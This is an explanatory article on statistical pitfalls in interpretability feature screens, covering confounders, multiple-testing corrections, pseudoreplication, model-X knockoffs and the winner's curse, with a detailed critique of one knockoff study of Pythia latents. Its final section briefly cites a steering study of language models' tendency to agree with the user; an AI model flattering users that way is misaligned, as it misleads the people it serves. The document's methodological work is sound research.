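# Confounding and selection in reports of which neurons and features matter

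## What a feature screen measures and what its results can claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it concerns language models, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. A feature screen, a common type of study, measures thousands or millions of a model's internal units on texts with and without some label, and lists the units whose response differs most between the two groups. Researchers have run screens for French text, Go code, the names of athletes and step-by-step reasoning, and have called the top units in the reasoning screens "reasoning features". Whether the list supports such a name depends on what causes the differences in response.

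### Neurons, latents and activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation at that token, so a text of 500 tokens yields 500 activations per neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports about 12,000 neurons in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and about 524,000 in the one with 6.9 billion.

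It is hard to say what concept a single neuron represents. In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs containing "social" or "security". On a wider body of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

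Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a separate network, trained to rewrite the activations at one place in the model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at a token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that sets how much of that direction goes into the mix. The training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises large values of f, which drives most of them to zero. The dictionary entries are the SAE's latents and the f values are their activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active at any one token.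 The latents were mostly new objects. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest SAE, even the best-matching neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also depended on the size of the dictionary, since a single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE became eleven narrower ones in the largest.

The word feature covers both neurons and latents: any unit whose activation a researcher measures. (Gurnee and colleagues use it for the property of the text instead.)

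### The screen, step by step

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current screen and then tests what it finds. The screen runs two collections of text through the model, one with written-out reasoning and one without, and records the activation of every SAE latent at every token.

The label applies to the whole text but activations are per token, so the next step is pooling, which turns a feature's many activations on a text into one number. Ma and colleagues take the maximum, the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues took the mean when they looked for features of a language. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, mostly used only the last token's activation. The choice affects which features score highly. A mean favours features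 that stay on throughout a text, and it cannot separate a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs, because both have a higher mean on French sentences. With a maximum, a feature can score highly by firing on a single word. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum partly to reduce the influence of text length, though a longer text still gives a feature more tokens on which to fire.

The next step is to score each feature. Suppose a feature's pooled activation averages 1.9 on the reasoning texts and 1.1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each group.

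- Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, is 0.8.
- The correlation between the activation and a label coded 0 or 1, with equally many texts in each group, is d/√(d² + 4), about 0.37.
- The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random reasoning text has a higher activation than a random text from the other group. If both groups follow bell curves it is about 0.71, where 0.5 would be a coin toss.
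- A logistic regression of the label on this one feature gives, under the same bell curves, a coefficient of 0.8: each extra unit of activation adds 0.8 to the log-odds that the text is a reasoning text.

In this simple case, all four scores express the same gap. Real SAE latents are zero most of the time and far from normally distributed, so the scores can rank them differently, although Ma and colleagues report consistent results across the measures they tried. In a regression on many features at once, by contrast, each coefficient depends on which other features are in the model, which is the source of the Table 2 fallacy.

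Finally, the researcher ranks the features and names the top ones. Ma and colleagues rank by Cohen's d and keep the top 100 as candidates. The top scores in such a ranking tend to overestimate the real differences. To name a feature, the researcher or a language model reads the texts on which it fires most. The name can be wrong even when the feature's score is excellent. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

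Feature screens follow an older method called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and Gurnee and colleagues restricted theirs to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method searches for the single best neuron. Trying every subset of k neurons is infeasible for all but small problems, so they first filtered neurons by the difference in mean activation between the two classes. They then chose among the remaining neurons, either with an exact optimiser (for small k) or by repeatedly refitting the probe and dropping the neurons with small coefficients. They did this for over 100 labels in seven models and scored the probes on held-out texts, which they had not used to select neurons or fit probes.

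The study's main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts flagged by the probe that carry the label) and recall (the share of texts with the label that the probe flags). High recall with low precision suggests a neuron that responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests a neuron that responds to something narrower.

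### Four claims behind one score

A high score for a feature can seem to support any of these:

1. The feature predicts the label.
2. It is the only feature that does so.
3. It represents the concept in its name.
4. The network uses it to produce its output.

A feature's score supports only the claim about prediction, and even that needs held-out data and some allowance for the number of features tested. The other claims can lack support even when a feature predicts well, as a case from Kantamneni and colleagues shows. In one of their datasets, a single latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset ended in a period more often, the human texts ended in a space more often, and the probe saw only the last token.

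A feature that detects only a final period could do as well. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 84% of the AI texts and 20% of the human texts ended in a period. A feature that was on for a final period and off otherwise would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.82. The latent does predict the label, but its score doesn't rule out other features that respond to a final period, and an ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations also picked up on punctuation. The name "AI-written text" would be wrong, since the latent also activates on human sentences that end in a period. The score gives no reason to think that the model uses this latent to tell AI text from human text, or that it makes the distinction at all.

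The failures also occur one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. In that case only uniqueness fails, and prediction and meaning are intact. They also give several cases where the failure is in what a neuron represents. Neurons that seemed to mark athletes of a particular sport fired on most words related to that sport, except for the hockey neuron, which looked more like a Canada neuron. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to lower the score much. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for mentions of living rooms with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation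 into French, where it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

A probe's success in predicting a property does not show that the network uses it, because a network can carry information that its task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal representations. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with, since probe accuracy fell to around 60%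 when those representations were replaced with random starting values.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between what a latent represents and how the model uses it. One of their latents fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They state that these tests show only what the latent responds to. To test its effect, they forced it to a high value while the model read a correct program, and the model produced an error message. This intervention provides evidence about the latent's effect that no ranking of associations contains.

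Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, frame the problem in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Whether a concept can be read off a layer is one estimand, and how the output would change if someone altered that layer is another. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. They labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the same mismatch among the field's basic failure modes and gives the example of reporting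 decodability as computation. The mismatch can mislead, since *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective features are often not the ones with the largest causal effects.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal diagrams can show why an association between two variables differs from the effect of one on the other. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to what it affects. The definitions here follow Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of how health researchers use such diagrams. Only 48 of the 234 health articles they reviewed stated an estimand, so vagueness about estimands is not unique to interpretability. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it transmits association and closed if it does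 not.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose half of a model's prompts are medical, and a feature fires on 80% of the medical prompts and 10% of the rest. The model answers 40% of medical prompts wrongly and 10% of the rest, whether or not the feature fires. Over all prompts, the error rate is 37% when the feature is on and 15% when it is off, so a screen for "error features" would flag the feature. But the topic drives both the activation and the errors, so the difference falls to zero when the topic is held fixed.

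A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treat neurons as mediators between a prompt and the model's next word. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. That change is the total effect of the swap, through all paths. The direct effect is the change that remains when the word is swapped but a chosen neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". They also measured the indirect effect, by leaving "nurse" in place and setting the neuron to its value for "man".

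Suppose all the effects are linear. If a swap raises a neuron by 2, each unit of the neuron raises the output by 3, and the swap adds 1 to the output by other routes, then the total effect is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and the direct effect is 1. A researcher who adjusts for the neuron and reports 1 has correctly calculated the direct effect, but not the total effect.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create an association between them even when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, half contain an error, and the two properties are unrelated. If a dataset keeps only answers that are long or contain an error, half of its answers with an error will be long, but all of its answers without an error will be long, because short answers without errors were excluded. A feature that responds only to length will then predict correct answers.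 Inclusion in the dataset is the collider, and the association exists only among the answers that were kept.

### What is special about networks

Drawing a causal diagram for a disease takes guesswork, but researchers already know much of the diagram for a network because they know the exact order of computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network together with a distribution of inputs as a causal model whose diagram is the computation graph. Vig and colleagues point out that a researcher can also run the same text through a network twice and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

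Whether a feature could cause a label depends on what the label describes. Some labels describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it refused or answered wrongly, and a feature may help cause that behaviour. But "French", "written by ChatGPT" and "contains reasoning" describe the text, which is fixed before the network computes anything, so no activation can cause them. The text is also a common cause of every activation in the network, so two features can rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

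A researcher also usually can't change the label without changing the rest of the text. Ma and colleagues note that written-out reasoning differs from direct answers in vocabulary and style, and that words like "Wait", "But" and "Let" recur in it. A feature for one of those words can therefore separate the two sets of texts as well as a feature for reasoning could. The result depends heavily on the texts chosen for comparison, which Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a search for a "politician" feature. If the dataset contains only the names of people, some of them politicians, a feature for politics in general will score as well as one for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a feature for people in general will do nearly as well, since random tokens rarely name anyone.

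## Chance associations when thousands of features are tested

Testing every feature in a network against one label will turn up some associations by chance. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature were unrelated to the label. An unrelated feature gets a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty. If a researcher tests all 32,768 latents of an SAE and none is related to the label, the expected number with p below 0.05 is 32,768 × 0.05, or about 1,638.

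Correlation among the latents doesn't change this average, but correlated latents tend to pass or fail together, so the count can be far lower in one screen and far higher in another. If the latents were independent, the count would usually be within about 80 of 1,638. Reading the texts on which the latents fire doesn't show which associations are due to chance, because a latent that responds reliably to place names has a sensible description even if its association with "hallucination" is accidental.

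In practice some features will be related to the label and most won't. If 2,500 of the 32,768 latents have p below 0.05, chance could account for as many as 1,638 of them, about two-thirds of the list. (The brain scan of a dead salmon behind the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was an argument for correcting for this.)

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

A correction can control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set of tests. For ten independent tests of unrelated features at the 0.05 level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and for 32,768 tests it is practically 100%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false, where the share counts as zero if a screen has no findings.

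The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of any false finding, by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests at a level of 0.05, the cutoff for each test is 0.005. The probability of any false finding is then at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest k at which the p-value is at or below its cutoff, and declares that feature and every feature ranked above it. Here are both corrections on ten invented p-values:

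| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without correction, five of the ten features pass. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg works by estimating what share of the passing features are false. If all ten features were unrelated to the label, a cutoff at the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.019, would let through 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 features on average. Four features passed, so the estimated false share is 0.19/4, just under 5%. Including the fifth feature would raise the estimate to 0.48/5, nearly 10%, which is over the 5% limit.

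The choice between them depends on the consequences of a false finding. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that fire differently when GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, fails at a simple task. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They tested 24,576 latents on 300 prompts, of which the model got 61 wrong. Because a person was going to read the description of each significant latent, they preferred strict control to a longer list and used Holm's method. This method tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni cutoff, the next at 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until a p-value misses its cutoff. In the table above, it would also stop after two. A researcher who plans a quick follow-up test of every candidate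 might reasonably prefer the FDR.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, chance alone would have given about 1,229 latents a p-value below 0.05 without correction. After Holm's correction, 146 latents passed. Chance is a poor explanation for those 146, but the correction does not address other explanations. In 45 of the prompts, the object being given was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped those prompts, only five latents passed. Some of that fall is due to lost statistical power, because only 19 failures remained. But the largest Cohen's d also fell, from 2.93 to about 1.40, so much of the original list seems to have reflected a single word in the prompts.

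Any correction for multiple testing must count every test that was run. A researcher who screens twelve layers with 32,768 latents each and reports only the best layer has still run 393,216 tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, is designed to correct for every comparison run, including those a user would have left out of the report.

Benjamini-Hochberg has a further weakness when features are correlated. Its guarantee covers only independent p-values and certain kinds of dependence. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, note that its FDR usually stays below the target under other kinds of dependence too, but that the share of findings that are false can then vary wildly from study to study. An FDR of 5% is an average, so nineteen screens could have no false findings while every finding in a twentieth is false.

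### Tokens from one text are not separate observations

All of these corrections assume valid p-values. A feature screen can easily produce invalid ones if it treats each token as an observation. When a label belongs to a whole text, the tokens in that text share the label as well as a topic, an author and a style, so their activations resemble one another. Counting such repeated measurements as independent is a mistake that the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication.

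The survey statistician Kish supplied a measure of the damage, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation. If each text has m tokens, and r is the correlation between a feature's activations at two tokens of the same text, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many independent tokens would carry the same information. For 4,096 texts of 200 tokens each with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 819,200 tokens carry about as much information as 39,000 independent ones. Longer texts would hardly help, because the effective number approaches 4,096/0.1 = 40,960 as the texts get longer but never exceeds it.

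A standard error computed from all 819,200 tokens is too small by a factor of √20.9, about 4.6. If every latent had this r, an unrelated latent would get a p-value below 0.05 about 67% of the time. About 29% of unrelated latents would pass even the Bonferroni cutoff for 32,768 tests, producing about 9,600 false findings.

Judging by related data, the invented r of 0.1 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for language models' scores on tests whose questions come in groups. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that accounted for grouping was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. Because the size of the problem varies this much, a researcher has to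 measure it for the feature and texts being studied.

The simplest fix is to pool each feature to one number per text, as most of the screens described earlier do, and run the test across texts. A researcher who wants to keep the tokens can use clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each text, or a bootstrap that resamples whole texts (the method in *evalci*). Both methods change only the uncertainty of the estimated association, not the estimate itself. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, each of 116 survey questions was repeated with up to 2,700 invented biographies. After accounting for repeated questions and biographies, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

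Pooling by text is not always enough, because texts can come in clusters too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their 300 prompts from four sentence patterns, eight objects, eight places and 29 names. For a latent that responds to the object, these prompts contain eight distinct cases, and 50,000 prompts from the same generator would still contain eight. Clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50.

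### When the sample is very large

In a dataset of a million independent texts, a feature can pass a corrected significance test even if it barely predicts the label. The standard error of Cohen's d is about √(2/n) when d is small and each of the two groups has n texts. With 2,048 texts per group, a feature needs a d of about 0.15 to pass Bonferroni's cutoff for 32,768 tests. With 500,000 texts per group, the required d falls below 0.01. A d of 0.01 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.503, where 0.5 is chance.

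The tiny associations found when thousands of features are tested are usually real. Two collections of text never match exactly in length, topic and punctuation, and most features respond at least slightly to something that differs between them. The hypothesis of exactly zero difference is therefore false for nearly every feature, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't help, because it guards against false findings, and these findings are true but too small to matter.

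Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect their analysis to become more powerful with 50,000 prompts, and it would, in the narrow sense that it could detect smaller effects. A latent needed a d of roughly 0.7 to reach significance with 300 prompts, but would need only about 0.05 with 50,000 independent prompts and the same failure rate. About 96% of their latents had a d between −0.2 and 0.2, which they describe as no discrimination between failures and successes, and many of those could become significant.

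At that scale, p-values no longer sort the features usefully, so researchers have to sort them by the size of the difference, d. They can report d with a confidence interval, or choose the smallest difference worth knowing about, say 0.2, and test whether a feature's d exceeds that instead of zero. The threshold is a judgement, but readers can at least see what it is.

### Knockoffs

The tests so far take one feature at a time. A feature can pass such a test just because it is correlated with another feature that predicts the label better. A stricter test would measure whether a feature carries information about the label that the other features lack.

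Putting all the features into a single logistic regression gives unreliable p-values when there are many features relative to the number of observations. Candès and colleagues simulated regressions with 200 features and 500 observations. The p-value of a feature with no effect was below 0.05 in 17 to 19% of the simulations, and below 0.001 in up to 2.3%, more than twenty times too often. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would not have fixed this, because it assumes the original p-values are valid.

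Knockoffs avoid p-values altogether. Barber and Candès introduced them for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), and Candès and colleagues extended them to any relation between features and label. The extended version has the name model-X knockoffs because it requires a model of the features (X) and none of how the label depends on them. It goes as follows:

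1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy, its knockoff, from the activations alone and without looking at the labels. The copies must be good enough that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the originals and the copies together. A common choice is the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
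3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute size of the original's coefficient minus that of the copy's coefficient.
4. Find the smallest cutoff t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target FDR.
5. Select the features with W ≥ t.

A null feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known. It is interchangeable with its copy in the fitted model, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a large negative W therefore estimates how many null features have a large positive W. Suppose 40 features have a W of at least 0.5 and three have a W of −0.5 or less. The estimated false share is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%, so a researcher with a target of 10% can select all 40. Because of the added 1, a target of 10% allows either no selections or at least ten.

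A cruder control would shuffle each feature's values across the texts. Shuffling removes any link to the label, but it also removes the feature's correlations with other features. A null feature that is correlated with a relevant one could then easily score higher than its shuffled version. A knockoff keeps those correlations, so they raise its score equally.

### A knockoff screen for sentiment

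Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to latents from an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The texts were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. That is far too few sentences to estimate the correlations among all the latents, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter ignores the labels, so it does not favour latents that match them by chance. The copies came from a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same means and covariances as the latents, and the model in step 2 was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

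At a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed, about a quarter. Under the selection rule, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or less, since a twelfth would have pushed the estimate above 10%. If the copies are sound, 129 against at most 11 is strong evidence that many of these latents carry information about sentiment. This is stronger support than most feature screens offer, and the study's caution about uncorrected correlations is justified, but several of its conclusions go further than this evidence.

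Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active latents encode information about the task and that 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". That doesn't follow, because failure to select a latent doesn't show that it is null, and a null latent need not be noise. If two identical latents both track sentiment perfectly, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null by definition. Candès and colleagues give a less artificial case in which the label depends on X₁ + X₂ and a third variable equals X₁ − X₂. Any of the three variables can be worked out from the other two, so all three are null. When latents are similar but not identical, the lasso may pick just one, as *Power analysis of knockoff filters for correlated designs* (2019) points out.

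The method can also miss latents that add something. Enkhbayar used equi-correlated knockoffs, which give every feature's copy the same degree of separation from its original. When some features are strongly correlated, this forces all of the copies to be close to their originals. Candès and colleagues warn that this leads to "very low power" in high dimensions, because the fitted model can no longer separate a relevant feature from its copy. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) found that other constructions had substantially more power, including on features that do not follow bell curves. The study of Pythia doesn't estimate how many relevant latents it missed. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025), Fan, Gao and colleagues studied drug resistance in HIV and found between 10% and 64% of the relevant mutations, depending on the drug and the statistic.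 If the range were similar for Pythia, a great many of the 383 latents that did not pass could be relevant.

### Do bell-curve copies fit sparse latents?

The FDR guarantee is exact only if the copies follow the true distribution of the features. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of Enkhbayar's top ten latents was active on just 5% of the sentences. A copy drawn from a bell curve will almost never be exactly zero and can be negative, so a flexible enough model could tell it from the original without using the label.

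*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested copies that match only means and covariances, as Enkhbayar's do. They controlled the FDR for bell-curve features, simulated genetic data and a mixture of bell curves. They failed for features with heavy tails and in a simulation that resembles an SAE, where a random 30 of 100 features were active in each observation and the rest were zero. Those features were only weakly correlated but highly dependent, and covariances don't capture that kind of dependence.

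The FDR can still stay near its target when the assumed distribution is wrong. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the FDR rises only a little above its target if the assumed distribution is close to the true one. Fan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, bell-curve copies keep the FDR at its target as the sample grows, even when the features follow another distribution. In their HIV data, where each feature is the presence or absence of a mutation, the FDR was near the target in almost all cases. But their proof covers statistics that depend only on means and covariances, and coefficients from a penalised logistic regression depend on more than that. They conjecture that statistics built on higher moments need copies that match those moments too.

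So it is uncertain whether the FDR among the 129 latents was 10%. The filter may have helped, since seven of the top ten latents were active on more than half of the sentences and are less sparse than a typical latent. A simulation could largely settle this. *Deep Knockoffs* recommends keeping the real features, generating artificial labels from a known subset of them, and running the whole procedure many times. Because the researcher knows which features produced the labels, they can measure both the FDR and the power. Enkhbayar reports no such check, although the necessary activations were already available.

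### The supporting numbers

Enkhbayar offers three further figures as support, but they add little because the procedure had already sorted the latents by W. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, and the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 1.79. If the 512 values of W had been normally distributed noise, taking the top quarter would have produced a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of at least 2.5, larger than the reported one.

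The remaining figure is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the training data. The study attributes it in one place to a model that used only the selected latents and in another to the model with all 512 latents and their copies. The difference matters because adding inputs can raise training accuracy even when the inputs are random. An ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 random inputs would get about 72% of 4,096 random labels right on the data used to fit it. With 129 random inputs it would get about 57%, or somewhat more if the inputs had been chosen using the same labels. The lasso penalty lowers such figures by an unknown amount. Accuracy on held-out data would have made these estimates unnecessary.

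Enkhbayar also singles out the latents with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as patterns that are "actively misleading for the task". Knockoff theory explains these values by chance, since null features get a negative W half of the time, and the method depends on this. These latents are more useful for showing how large a W chance can produce, as −0.445 is further from zero than the selected latents' average of 0.363.

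The method also does not allow a researcher to state, as Enkhbayar suggests, that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so a single run could include around 13 false discoveries, or occasionally 30. The list of discoveries may change from run to run because the copies are random, and the study used only one random seed. When *Deep Knockoffs* redrew the copies 100 times for data on HIV mutations, the selections based on bell-curve copies were not very stable.

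The selected latents are associated with sentiment given the other 511, but this is not evidence that Pythia uses them, because the labels describe the reviews and not the model's behaviour. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance and proposes combining knockoffs with interventions. Testing all 512 latents by intervention without correcting for multiple tests would again risk chance findings.

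## The winner's curse: why the top features look stronger than they are

A feature can be associated with a label and still have a score that is much too high. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some chance error. Features with positive errors are more likely to pass a significance threshold and reach the top of a ranking, so the features a researcher singles out tend to have positive errors. Their errors will be different on new texts, and their scores usually fall. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

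### Deriving the bias

Let z be a feature's measured effect divided by its standard error, and let t be the same ratio for the true effect. Over many repetitions of the study, z follows a bell curve around t with a standard deviation of 1, so on average it is correct. Now suppose the researcher reports the feature only if z is above a threshold c. The average of the reported values is

t + φ(c − t)/(1 − Φ(c − t))

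where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The second term is the average error among the repetitions in which the feature passes. To pass, the error u = z − t has to exceed c − t, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(c − t). Integrating u·φ(u) over those cases gives φ(c − t), because the derivative of −φ(u) is u·φ(u). Dividing by the probability of passing gives the average.

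Here are some values for the usual 0.05 threshold (c = 1.96) and for the Bonferroni threshold with 10,000 tests (c = 4.56):

| True value t | Passes at c = 1.96 | Average reported value | Passes at c = 4.56 | Average reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.02% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.3 | 6% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 67% | 5.5 |
| 7 | almost always | 7.0 | 99% | 7.0 |

With 200 texts in each group, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.1, so a feature with a true d of 0.3 has an expected t of about 3. It passes the Bonferroni threshold in 6% of screens, and when it does, its reported d averages 0.5. A feature with a true d of only 0.1 has nearly the same average reported d when it passes, because a weak feature's reported d depends mostly on the threshold and very little on its true d.

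In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search for latents linked to GPT-2's failures, a latent needed a d of roughly 0.7 to pass. A latent with a true d of 0.4 would have passed about 2% of the time, and when it did, its reported d would have averaged about 0.75. Their largest d was so far above the threshold that this bias would hardly affect it, so something else must explain why it fell when the "keys" prompts were removed.

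### Whether a stricter threshold helps

A stricter correction reduces the number of false findings but always increases the overestimation for a feature of a given strength. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, warn brain-imaging researchers of this trade-off. So, Yip and Sham (2010), in *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, find the bias most prominent when a study has low power and an extreme threshold. Yet Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates*, suggest using a stricter threshold to reduce the bias.

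A stricter threshold can increase or reduce the overestimation on a list, because it also changes which features are on the list. Suppose a screen includes 1,000 features with a true t of 3 and 50 with a true t of 10. At a threshold of 1.96, the values on the list are about 8% too high overall. At 4.56 they are 17% too high, since about 59 of the weaker features still pass, and those are the ones whose estimates chance raised the most. At 6.5 almost none of the weaker features pass, and the overestimation falls to about 0.2%. A stricter threshold reduces the bias of the list only if some features are much stronger than the rest and the threshold is high enough to separate them. If all the true associations are weak, it makes the bias worse.

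### Ranking bias

A researcher could avoid the threshold by publishing the estimate for every feature. The estimate for a feature chosen in advance would then be unbiased, but the estimate for the top-ranked feature would still tend to be too high, because that feature ranks first partly by luck. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, call this ranking bias and distinguish it from the bias due to a threshold.

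Suppose all 10,000 features in a table have a true d of 0.3, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates in the table will average about 0.3. The largest of 10,000 such errors averages 3.85 standard deviations, so the top row will show a d of about 0.69. The bottom row will be too low by about the same amount. If the features are correlated, their errors are too, and the extremes are usually closer together.

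True effects vary in practice, so part of the top feature's lead is real. If the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the real part of the lead is on average

s²/(s² + e²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this result to study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. In a screen of 10,000 features where s and e are both 0.1, the top feature would have a measured d about 0.54 above the average, of which only 0.27 would be real. The full table is still worth publishing because readers can estimate s from the spread of the estimates and their standard errors, which they can't do from a list of the top 20.

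### Choosing the layer, the pooling rule and the steering strength

The same bias arises when a researcher tries several analyses of one feature and reports the best. Four layers and four pooling rules give sixteen combinations. If all sixteen had the same true effect and independent errors, the best estimate would be too high by 1.77 standard errors on average. Analyses of the same texts share much of their error, so the actual bias is smaller but not zero.

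Steering experiments involve such choices too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers swept over all layers of a model, then steered the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. They ran the sweep on training transcripts, which leaves other transcripts free for an unbiased estimate. Researchers must also choose a steering strength, the multiple of the feature's direction that they add to the activations. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, the researchers chose the strength on one half of the questions because choosing it on the test data would inflate the results. The separation was incomplete, but 85 to 88% of the test questions had played no part in the tuning.

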